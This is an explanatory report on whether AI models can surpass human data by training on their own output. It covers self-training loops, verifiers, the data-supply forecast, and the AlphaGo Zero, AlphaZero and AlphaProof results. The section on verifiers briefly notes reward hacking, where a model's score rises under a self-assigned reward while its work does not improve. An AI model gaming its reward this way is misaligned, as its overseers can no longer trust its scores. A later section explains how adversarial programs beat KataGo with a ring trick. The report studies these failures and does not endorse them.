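# Can AI models improve beyond human data by training on their own output, and stay general?

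## What it means for a model to train on its own output

A generative AI model trains on its own output when text, solutions, problems or game records it has produced go into its training data. Researchers call this material synthetic or model-generated data. When the updated model then generates the next batch, the process is a self-training loop, and each pass is a round. Self-training is decades older than language models. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) traces it to 1965, as a way to expand a small set of labelled examples by having a model label more.

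Language models have made self-training a busy field. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on AI systems that take part in their own improvement. Of these, 340 concern loops that change a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers working on these loops hope to escape the cost and limits of human-written data. The obvious objection is that a model's output contains nothing the model did not already have.

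### From human text to a trained model

Developers build a language model in stages, and pretraining is by far the largest. The model processes an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts its weights to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes this mathematically as a search for the weights that bring the model's distribution of text as close as possible to the distribution of the data. The result is called a base model. It produces fluent text and encodes a great deal of knowledge, but developers have not yet adapted it to a particular job. Everything it can do at this point comes from fitting text written mostly by people.

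Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on a much smaller set of example prompts and responses. According to Amo Alonso and Pavone, it mostly shapes how the model responds and adds little raw capability. Human experts can write the example responses, or the model can generate them, which is the simplest way for it to train on its own output.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer without using an example response, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the version with automatic checks, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), as a method for tasks that require factual correctness, such as mathematics and coding. Since the model trains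 on answers it has just produced, reinforcement learning is already a self-training loop with very short rounds.

### One round of the loop

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes et al., 2023) describes a simple example of a model training on its own output. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, used PaLM 2 models, 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, and 2,342 introductory programming problems from the APPS dataset. The model wrote 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and 64 to each programming problem. A program compared the final answers with the known ones, or ran the code against test cases, and discarded whatever failed. The researchers kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate the training set. They fine-tuned the base model on those solutions, had the improved model write a new batch, and repeated the process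 a few times.

Most methods share the same basic structure. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) reduces several dozen of them to three steps: generation, reward and optimization. The reward can be a pass-or-fail filter, a numerical score or a ranking of answers, and its form largely determines the training algorithm.

What the model trains on in any round is a mixture. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write it as a weighted sum:

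Dₜ = (1 − λₜ) D₀ + λₜ pₜ

Here D₀ is the distribution of human data, pₜ is the distribution of the current model's output in round t, and λₜ is the share of the mixture that comes from the model. Training uses only human data when λₜ = 0 and only the model's own output when λₜ = 1. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models* (2024) gives a more general version, in which the output of each earlier model has its own weight.

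The formula as it stands has no filter in it. Singh and colleagues show that scoring the answers amounts to replacing pₜ with a reweighted distribution:

qₜ(y | x) ∝ r(x, y) pₜ(y | x)

where x is a problem, y an answer and r the reward. Suppose r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a quarter of the model's answers to some problem are correct. Then the wrong answers vanish and each correct one becomes four times as common. But an answer that the model never produces stays missing, however good the filter. Anything more has to come from the training step, where fitting good answers to some problems can change what the model does on others, or from an outside signal: information that enters the loop from somewhere other than the model.

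### Four design choices

Two loops with this same basic structure can behave very differently, depending mostly on who or what writes the problems and checks the answers, whether human data stays in the training mixture, and which model each round starts from.

In many experiments, people write the problems. *STaR* (2022), an early loop for reasoning in language models, began with a set of problems and their answers, and kept the model's written reasoning whenever it led to the right answer. Other methods begin with problems but no answers. A few begin with no data and use self-play, in which a "proposer" model writes problems and a "solver" model, trained alongside it, answers them. A model can overfit to a fixed set of problems. Singh and colleagues suspected this had happened when their model's scores on new programming problems fell in the second round while training performance kept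 rising.

The checker, or verifier, varies even more. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists known answers, written principles, a majority vote among the model's own answers, and the model itself as judge. Chen and colleagues rank such signals from most to least reliable: proof checkers, running the code, trained or prompted judges, and a model's own confidence or self-agreement. The less reliable signals cover more tasks. In the papers they survey, models improve most where the signal is most reliable, though they present this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. A reward that comes only from the model's own outputs or judgements is a self-assigned reward. It carries an evident risk of reward hacking, in which the model's score rises but its work doesn't improve.

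Even when the correct answer is known, checking against it can miss errors in the reasoning. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) gives the example of a solution that states 9 × 5 = 50 partway through but still ends with the correct answer, 45. A filter that checks only the final answer accepts this solution, and the model then trains on the false step.

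*Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) distinguishes a "full synthetic" cycle, where each new model trains only on its predecessor's output, from cycles that retain real data or add fresh data every round. Its first experiments with fresh data added nine parts of generated text to one part of real text. The choice of how much human data to include matters most where nobody checks the output, because repeated training on unchecked text can cause model collapse, the loss of rare content and later of quality. Papers with "beyond human data" in the title rarely do without human data. Singh and colleagues put no human-written solutions into their mixture, so λₜ was 1 for solutions, but the problems, reference answers and test cases all came from outside the model. They list the need for a human-collected problem set among the method's limitations.

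Methods also differ in which model they start from in each round. In some experiments on unchecked output, researchers train a new model from scratch every time, as *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) recounts. Other methods return to the base model, as *STaR* does to avoid overfitting, or continue from the previous round's model. When Singh and colleagues compared these last two options, both did about equally well on APPS, but restarting from the base model gave clearly better results on HumanEval, a programming test outside the training set. *RLoop* (2025) similarly reports that, in reinforcement learning, resetting the model between phases led to less forgetting and more varied solutions than one uninterrupted run. Restarting stops the side effects of each round from accumulating in the weights, but earlier rounds still have some influence because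 the new training data comes from the latest model.

### Three questions that experiments can test

The report's question has three separate parts: whether training on its own output gives a model abilities that the human data did not supply, whether the gains continue over many rounds, and whether the model stays general.

A higher test score does not establish new ability, because the model may simply have become more consistent at something it could already do now and then. Two measures help to separate the cases. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in ten has a pass@1 of 10% but, with independent attempts, a pass@50 of more than 99%. If training lifts its pass@1 to 90%, users will notice a great difference, although the solution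 was within reach all along. In practice researchers draw n answers, count the c correct ones and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the probability of picking k answers that are all wrong. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this estimate is unbiased, whereas plugging the measured pass@1 into 1 − (1 − pass@1)ᵏ gives a figure that is consistently too low.

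Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use pass@k at large k to mark the boundary of what a model can solve, and compare that boundary before and after training. Researchers dispute what such comparisons prove. k has to stay realistic (128 or 1,024, say), because with an astronomically large k even random strings of tokens would eventually contain the right answer. In mathematics, a lucky guess also counts as a solution unless somebody reads the reasoning. Finally, the test compares a model with its base model, not with the human data, so an ability that is new to the base model might still be one that the human text contained and pretraining failed to extract.

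The base model's existing abilities matter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which the same reinforcement learning recipe greatly improved reasoning in Qwen models but failed entirely on Llama models. It attributes the difference to habits such as self-correction, which the Qwen models had already picked up from earlier training on text rich in reasoning. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) likewise classes most loops in which a model trains on its own output as reshaping what the model can already produce. That is a sensible default, and a claim of new ability needs evidence strong enough to overturn it.

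Testing whether gains continue is simpler, since it only takes more rounds. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) ran loops on three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and saw accuracy level off or dip after four or five rounds. Singh and colleagues got most of their programming gain in the first round, while their larger model was still improving slightly at mathematics in the third, from 41% to 41.9%. A loop that stalls after three rounds can still be useful for training, but it can't support a claim of open-ended improvement.

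Generality has three parts that researchers can measure:

- **Old skills kept.** The model should still do what it could do before the loop. Singh and colleagues checked this on BIG-Bench Hard, a suite of 23 varied tasks, and found no major losses.
- **Gains carried to untrained tasks.** Wu and colleagues trained on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, and tested on algebra problems from MATH, sorted into five levels of difficulty.
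- **Varied output.** They also drew 50 answers per problem and counted distinct phrases, differences in meaning and distinct equations.

These parts can get worse while ordinary accuracy improves. In Wu and colleagues' loops, pass@1 rose while the variety of answers fell, and two of their three training methods made the model worse at the algebra problems. The model from the first round could already solve nearly all of the problems that later rounds had apparently learned to solve, when given up to 64 attempts at each. The models were small and the loops short, so the results may not hold for larger systems, but they show that rising accuracy alone is weak evidence that a model has gained new abilities or stayed general.

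### Learning from a stronger model is a different thing

Much synthetic data comes from a different, more capable model. Training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" is called distillation, and it works well. Singh and colleagues found that a smaller PaLM 2 model performed better when fine-tuned on solutions from a larger one than on its own filtered solutions, probably because the larger model had solved more of the training questions. Yue and colleagues call distillation and RLVR "fundamentally different", since distillation can give the student reasoning patterns it lacked.

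Distillation is poor evidence about self-training because the student's new ability already existed in the teacher, and distillation doesn't explain how the teacher got it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art because it needs an existing teacher.

Each round of self-training can also be described as distillation, with the previous round's model as the teacher, and *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* describes it this way, as a "lossy" transfer. But this teacher is no stronger than its student, so the student's gain needs another explanation. The distinction between self-training and distillation is less clear when a stronger model writes the problems or grades the work without supplying any answers itself. Yang and colleagues count such loops as self-improvement if they run without continuous human involvement. Their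 definition therefore includes a method in which a large model critiques and scores a small model's attempts, even though part of the gain may come from the large model's knowledge.

### What kinds of evidence there are

The strongest demonstrations come from games and formal proof, where the rules or a proof checker decide every result. They can show that a loop can pass human level, but not that it would do so on tasks without an exact check. Theory can establish what a loop must lose or can gain under stated assumptions, but real models may not meet those assumptions. Controlled experiments are the best guide to causes because they can change one design choice at a time, though most use small models and few rounds. Measurements of diversity and generality can reveal losses that a benchmark score doesn't show. Large deployed models provide the only evidence at full scale, but this evidence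 is the hardest to interpret because their developers combine human data, distillation and several kinds of reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues also point out that outsiders see only what the laboratories choose to publish.

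## The argument that superhuman ability needs more than human data

Self-training is cheaper than paying people to write, but its most ambitious supporters have another reason for wanting it. They argue that human data can't carry a model past human ability, however much of it developers collect. The best-known version comes from David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton predict that AI systems will come to learn mostly from "experience", meaning the data an agent generates by acting in an environment and observing what happens. Their reasoning comes down to four premises:

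1. A model that learns by imitating people cannot do better than those people.
2. The stock of high-quality human text is finite, and developers have used most of it or soon will.
3. Human judges cannot reward a good idea that they fail to recognise.
4. Experience is a source of data that grows and improves with the learner.

If all four premises hold, a model must get most of its training data from its own attempts to surpass people. The premise about supply is separate from the others, because even unlimited human text would not help a model surpass people if the model could only learn to match that text.

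### The imitation ceiling

Silver and Sutton accept that imitation can make a model competent at a huge range of tasks. They doubt it can take a model further, because new theorems and technologies are by definition absent from existing data. In their thought experiment, an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem through spirits, one from 1,000 years ago through God, and one from 300 years ago through Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by forming hypotheses and running experiments, which an imitator doesn't do.

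For pure imitation, the ceiling is a theorem. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, consider k experts who answer questions, with each question going to an expert chosen at random. A model that fits this data perfectly learns the average of the experts' answers:

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y | x)

where fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x. The model's expected score is then the average of the experts' scores, and an average can't exceed the best of them.

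The same paper shows that a small change in sampling can break this ceiling. Developers usually sample from a model at a "temperature" τ below 1. The standard method raises each learned probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose that every player in a set of chess games finds the best move in some position 60% of the time, and otherwise picks one of four bad moves, each 10% of the time. A perfect imitator at temperature 1 also finds the best move 60% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities are squared, and it finds the best move 90% of the time. Near zero, it does so almost every time. Lowering the temperature therefore works like a majority vote among the players, whose mistakes cancel out because they are scattered.

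Zhang and colleagues tested this by training language models with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of human games from the chess site Lichess. The records contained only the moves and the result, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model trained on games by players up to a certain rating, and the researchers then estimated the model's own rating from 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, set to three different strengths. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated at most 1,000 and at most 1,300 both reached about 1,500, which is about 500 points above the limit for the weaker group.

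But the model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. The researchers think this is because stronger players make less varied choices, which leaves less scattered error to remove, and they did find less variety in the moves of the higher-rated datasets. They write that a 1,000-rated player may resemble a "noisy" 1,500-rated player, but a 1,500-rated player doesn't resemble a noisy 2,000-rated one. Lowering the temperature raised the 1,000-rated model's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on an average move, but by much more in a few positions where a blunder would have badly hurt its chances.

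A vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share. If most players prefer the same bad move, a lower temperature makes the model choose it more often. Zhang and colleagues say their result is no evidence that a model can produce solutions that a human expert could not. But they also prove that pooling can do more than correct errors. When each expert is good in one area and guesses in the others, a low-temperature model beats all of them on any test that covers at least two of the areas. This probably describes large language models better, since they can draw on medicine, law and programming in a single answer. The premise therefore has to be weakened. A model trained by imitation can outperform every individual it learns from, but these results give no reason to expect it to exceed what the data collectively contains.

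Human data also contains more than opinion. The physicists who overturned older theories wrote down their measurements, and a model can train on those as well as on the theories. Human text includes experimental results, accident reports, prices and, in the Lichess records, who won. A model could find a pattern in such records that none of their authors noticed. Offline reinforcement learning tries to do this deliberately. It uses a fixed set of recorded actions and rewards to learn to act better than whoever produced the actions. It needs the record to include rewards, and the training can be unstable. A fixed record also covers only what somebody has already tried, so a model with a truly new hypothesis would often need a new measurement to test it.

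### How much human text is left

The standard estimate of the remaining supply is now two and a half years old. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and forecast that language models would use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. The team, led from the research group Epoch AI, started from the size of Google's index, which they put at roughly 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they arrived at these totals:

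| Source of text | Tokens, median estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 trillion | 100–260 trillion |
| Web pages indexed by search engines | 510 trillion | 130–2,100 trillion |
| Whole web, including closed platforms and messages | 3,100 trillion | 1,900–5,200 trillion |

To estimate how much of the indexed web is usable for training, Villalobos and colleagues made two adjustments. They lowered the estimate because much of the web is junk, and judged that developers could train on between 10% and 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without much loss of performance. They raised it because a model can train on the same text several times. Earlier experiments had suggested that repetition could make a dataset as useful as one at most 3 to 15 times its size, and the team capped the multiplier at 5 because higher values would waste a great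 deal of computing.

The largest training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year and held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024. Four more years at that rate gives 10 × 2.4⁴, or about 330 trillion tokens, which is roughly why the median forecast falls in 2028. The date comes about a year earlier if developers "overtrain" their models, which means training a smaller model on extra data so that it matches a larger one but costs less to run.

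The forecast window of 2026–2032 has now opened, and the *AI Index Report 2026* repeats the projection along with researchers' worries about "peak data", according to a commentary by Data Stewards. Elon Musk has gone further, claiming that AI developers have already exhausted all human data, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that the world has reached peak data. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* replies that almost all AI models have drawn on the public web, which leaves out a great deal of data. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 report on possible routes beyond human-level AI, is also less pessimistic and says that exponential growth in computing, models and data may continue for a number of years.

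Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens of private text, yet adding all of it would delay the data shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so quickly. Using this text would also violate people's privacy, and it is lower in quality and split among rival companies. Hiring ten million people to type for eight hours a day would produce only about 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

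Repetition is a more practical way to extend the supply of data. A contributor to *The data wall is important*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites experiments in which training on the same data about four times was no worse than having four times as much unique data, and sixteen passes were still highly useful. But the estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes the benefits of repetition and basic filtering, so neither is a reason to think the forecast is too pessimistic. More elaborate data selection does help, but Villalobos and colleagues describe the typical gains as modest.

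Better training methods could matter more. The computation needed to reach a given level of performance had been falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year, close to the rate at which datasets were growing. Part of that improvement came from models learning more per token, though nobody had established how much. Villalobos and colleagues themselves expected developers to get around the shortage.

The stock of human text is finite, but when it runs out depends on growth rates that could change. A shortage would make it more expensive to improve models by training on more of it, but would not show that whatever data replaces human text can take models past human ability.

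### What human judges cannot reward

Developers also have people rate a model's answers, then train the model on those ratings. Silver and Sutton call this "human prejudgement", because the rater decides whether an answer is good before anyone has acted on it. An expert might mark down health advice that would have worked, and training would then steer the model away from it. Silver and Sutton believe this usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, since a model can't discover strategies that its raters undervalue.

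Silver and Sutton's alternative is a grounded reward, a signal that comes from the environment as a consequence of the agent's actions. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate and sleep, a language tutor from exam results, and an agent designing materials from the tensile strength that a simulator computes. People can also provide this signal. Someone who eats a cake and reports whether it was tasty provides a grounded reward, but an expert who judges the cake only by its recipe does not. They write in a footnote that "experience and human data are not exact opposites." A dog, for example, learns entirely from experience, but much of that experience involves people.

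This definition divides the automatic checks used to train reasoning models into two kinds. Running a program shows what it does, while comparing an answer with a key written by experts shows only whether the model agrees with them. Silver and Sutton warn that a model trained to match expert answers may inherit the experts' mistakes. Singh and colleagues used both kinds of check, with tests for code and an answer key for mathematics. The difference hardly matters for school and competition mathematics, where the keys are nearly always right, but it would matter a great deal for unsolved problems, which have no key.

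The premise is true of judges who see only a proposal, but people can often recognise a good idea once they have seen it succeed. Silver and Sutton themselves give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself and found new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. Human experts might well have rejected some of those strategies in advance, but they adopted them after seeing them win. So the ceiling depends on the judges' evidence, and it is lowest in fields where good ideas look wrong at first and results take years.

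Measured consequences rarely capture everything people want. A tutor rewarded for exam results, for example, may drill its students on exam tricks. Silver and Sutton suggest letting a neural network choose and combine the signals to suit the user's goal, then adjusting that network according to how satisfied the user is. A small amount of human feedback could then direct a large amount of independent learning. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee an agent that does what people want. It also makes the system depend on human judgement again, although users now judge results, so harms they don't notice would go uncorrected.

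### Experience as a source that grows

Silver and Sutton argue that a learner will quickly outgrow any fixed procedure for making synthetic data, so the data has to improve as the learner does. Self-play in a board game meets this requirement because the opponent gets stronger as the player does.

A model learns little from problems it always solves, and under a pass-or-fail reward it gets no useful signal from problems it never solves. A fixed problem set therefore becomes less useful as the model improves, and more attempts at the same problems would add data without adding much to learn. The growth that the premise describes depends on both the learner and its environment. If the environment doesn't supply suitable new problems on its own, someone has to add them.

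Reinforcement learning reached or passed human level in many games and simulations during the 2010s, but these were closed problems with one precisely defined reward. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the agents "did not leap the gap" to open-ended problems. The field largely turned to language models because human text offered far greater breadth. Silver and Sutton expect agents that can operate computers and laboratory instruments to combine that breadth with the ability to make discoveries. In 2025 this was a prediction, supported mainly by results in mathematics and programming.

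Those two fields are unusual in how easily they provide experience, because a computer can check proofs or run programs millions of times. Drug development needs trials that take months or years, and Silver and Sutton suggest that such delays may naturally slow AI self-improvement. The delays would also slow the supply of training data in medicine and much of the rest of science. Villalobos and colleagues, who were studying the supply of training data rather than reinforcement learning, also concluded that models would probably have to learn from the real world at some point to surpass human knowledge about it. Their conclusion covers only knowledge about the real world, and a model can make a lot of progress in pure mathematics without a laboratory.

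### Starting without human data, or starting from it

People who accept these premises still disagree about whether to use human data at all. The more common approach is to pretrain a model on human text and then have it learn from its own attempts at tasks where success can be checked. Others take the stronger position that a system should discover knowledge for itself from the start.

Silver has founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, on the stronger position. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the London company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe. By September it had hired four of Silver's former colleagues from Google DeepMind, three of whom had worked on AlphaStar, a system that could beat top human players at the video game StarCraft II. Kahn reports that the company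 is committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, describes a "superlearner" that acquires all its knowledge from its own experience, without pretraining, starting with elementary motor skills. They were writing for Sequoia Capital, which has invested in the company and so has an interest in its success.

In an interview in WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026), Silver compared human data to a fossil fuel that has provided "an amazing shortcut", and self-taught systems to a renewable fuel that never runs out. He expects attempts to build superintelligence from language models to fail. Physics World had earlier quoted him at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum as saying that giving AI existing human knowledge leaves open the deepest question for AI, "how it can learn for itself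 to solve problems".

Starting without human data goes well beyond what Silver and Sutton propose in "Welcome to the Era of Experience." Their main example from mathematics is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that began with around a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more with the help of a proof checker. They also credit human data with reducing the need for exploration. A system that starts with nothing has to find its first rewards by trial and error, which is manageable in a game with a few legal moves but very hard when writing a correct proof. It would also have to learn human language, and what people want, through interaction.

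The argument for training without human data is that a pretrained model may never shed the assumptions it absorbed from people. This is possible, but the imitation ceiling doesn't establish it, because the ceiling applies to models that only imitate, and developers of current language models already add reinforcement learning on checked attempts. Determining whether pretraining leaves a lasting limit requires experiments on models that have had both pretraining and reinforcement learning, to see what the reinforcement learning can undo.

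### The missing signal

None of the four premises implies that a model can improve by training on its output alone. An agent's experience consists of what the agent does and how the environment responds, and only the response can give the agent new evidence. Text that a model writes and then trains on includes what the model did but no response from an environment. Sutton himself rejects such text as a substitute for experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his co-founder at a new company, Oak Lab, call synthetic data "a big mistake" and argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it needs constant correction.

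Models can certainly generate enough text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36.5 trillion a year, close to their own estimate of all the high-quality words in Common Crawl. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that year that the company had experimented with large amounts of synthetic data, but Fortune (2024) reported that he thought it would be "very strange" if the best way to train a model were to generate a quadrillion tokens and feed them back in. The argument from human limits gives developers a good reason to look for a signal that human text and human raters don't provide, but it leaves open whether a model's own output could ever be that signal without a response from anything outside the model.

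## Superhuman systems trained on self-generated games and proofs

Programs that learned entirely from their own games have overtaken the best human players at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and in 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. These successes show what is possible, but there are too few of them to show how widely such results will occur. The game results are easier to learn from because DeepMind published the whole training method. The proofs are more impressive, but their developers have published much less about how they trained the systems.

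### How AlphaGo Zero learned

The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 first learned to imitate human experts and then improved through self-play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that used no human games. It started with random weights and was given only the rules.

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network. Given a board position, it outputs a probability for each possible move, written **p**, and an estimate v of who will win. Training repeats four steps:

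1. The network guides a search. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue. They favour moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that earlier simulations have rarely tried.
2. The search chooses the move. The program counts how often the simulations tried each move and converts the counts into new probabilities, **π**. These usually favour much stronger moves than **p** does.
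3. The rules score the game. The same network plays both sides to the end, and every position in the game gets the label z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not.
4. The network trains on both results. Its weights change so that **p** moves closer to **π** and v moves closer to z.

The quantity that training reduces is

l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

where the first term penalises bad forecasts of the winner, the second penalises disagreement with the search, and the third keeps the weights θ small. The updated network then guides the next batch of searches, which makes them stronger too.

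So the network learns to copy a stronger player, the combination of itself and a search. Silver and colleagues measured both on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of the time. The fully trained network scored 5,185 with the search and 3,055 when it played the move it rated highest without searching. The lower score is still close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015, which did use a search. The network must therefore have learned much of what the searches found.

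The first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A larger network then trained for 40 days on 29 million games. It won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. The program generated all its training data, so λₜ was 1 in every round, yet Silver and colleagues did not see the forgetting that earlier research had led them to expect.

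### The comparison with human games

To find out what human data would have contributed, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted both the moves and the winners of professional games better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but it played worse. The self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training.

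This is unusually direct evidence for the imitation ceiling, because the two networks differed mainly in their data. It also shows that agreement with experts is a poor measure of skill once a player surpasses them. The victory over AlphaGo Master is weaker evidence for the ceiling, because Master used hand-designed features as well as human games, and the match can't separate their effects.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard corner sequences that professionals play, but later played previously unknown variations more often. It also learned in a different order from people. Beginners soon learn about ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

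### One method, three separate players

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, adapted AlphaGo Zero's method into AlphaZero, which could learn chess, shogi or Go. They removed techniques specific to Go, such as training on rotated copies of the board, and allowed for draws. AlphaGo Zero had replaced the network that generated its games only when a new one won 55% of the games in an evaluation match, whereas AlphaZero always used the latest weights.

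| Game | Training time needed to overtake a strong program | Result of a 100-game match after training |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, 4 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | Elmo, under 2 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, 8 hours | 60 wins, 40 losses against AlphaGo Zero after 3 days' training |

The short training times are a little misleading, since 5,000 specialised processors were generating games in parallel. In chess, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, so AlphaZero's advantage had to come from selecting better positions to examine. During training, it also found the twelve openings that people play most often, without using any human games.

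AlphaZero's training method works for several games, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each one, and the chess network can't play Go. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a single model can get much better at one thing through self-training and keep its other abilities.

### Why the loop worked in games

The rules of a board game are exact and complete, and the program has them. It can work out where any sequence of moves would lead without trying it in the real world, which makes the search possible. Few other activities allow this. A program planning a drug trial, for example, can't look ahead 1,600 times at how the patients will respond.

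The rules also provide a perfect verifier that takes almost no compute to run. The rules of Go determine exactly who has won, so the program can raise its score only by winning. Even two players moving at random will eventually finish a game and one of them will win, so the program has a reward to learn from in the first round of training, when the network is still untrained.

Self-play can also generate an unlimited number of games. Collecting 29 million games from professionals would be impossible, and each new batch of self-play games came from a stronger player than the last.

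Finally, the opponent is the same network as the learner, so it improves at the same rate and the games never become too easy or too hard to learn from. How a page of rules can produce so much skill is a theoretical puzzle, but in practice these four conditions were enough. Language models rarely meet all four. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *SPADE* that self-play is harder for language models because the goal is general ability on open-ended problems and because training at that scale is often unstable.

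### Gaps that self-play left open

A program that plays against a copy of itself doesn't learn to defend against plans that neither copy would try. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such plans against KataGo, a leading open-source Go program trained with a refined version of AlphaZero's method. They kept KataGo's weights fixed and trained a second program solely to beat it.

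This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat the adversary. In its best-known trick, the adversary lets KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late, and loses all of it. Strong players wouldn't normally try this, because a competent opponent would see the danger and escape, which is probably why the position was so rare in self-play. A Go expert on the research team learned to beat superhuman programs with the same trick, without a computer's help.

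KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training data. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense and two others. One alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo against them, and the other replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer. The defenses helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers won 91% of games against the version with added positions, 81% against the version trained against repeated attacks, and 78% against the vision transformer. Most of the successful attacks were still variations on the ring.

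The verifier scored every self-play game correctly, but it could only score games that KataGo had played. KataGo remains far stronger than any human in ordinary play, but the attacks show that a high average level can hide large gaps, even in a game with exact rules and as much training data as anyone wants. If self-training leaves gaps in Go, it is likely to leave more in a general-purpose model, and those will be harder to find.

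### AlphaProof and checked mathematics

Mathematics can also have an exact verifier if people or programs write the problem and its proof in a formal language. In Lean, a programming language of this kind, a computer checks every step. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025), Hubert, Mehta and colleagues at Google DeepMind used Lean to build AlphaProof, a theorem prover modelled on AlphaZero.

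Mathematics lacks two advantages of board games. Random proof steps almost never earn a first reward, so AlphaProof started with a network pretrained on code and mathematical text, then fine-tuned on proof steps from Mathlib, a large library of human-written mathematics in Lean. There is also no opponent to keep the problems at the right difficulty, so the system needed a huge supply of them. Another language model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean, often in many different ways, producing some 80 million formal statements.

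Some of these translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still use them because a mistranslated problem is still a definite mathematical statement that it could try to prove or disprove. Mistranslations could therefore waste effort without putting false proofs into the training set. The network suggested proof steps, a tree search explored them, and Lean showed what remained to be proved after each step. AlphaProof trained the network on every complete proof or disproof the search found, then used the improved network on the remaining statements.

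For the hardest problems, the developers ran the training loop again at test time. A language model wrote many variations of the problem AlphaProof had to solve, such as special cases and simpler versions. AlphaProof then trained on those, and what it learned from the easier ones helped it with the original. This took days of computing for each problem. Such training makes the network a specialist, which helps it find a proof but doesn't show that a model stays general.

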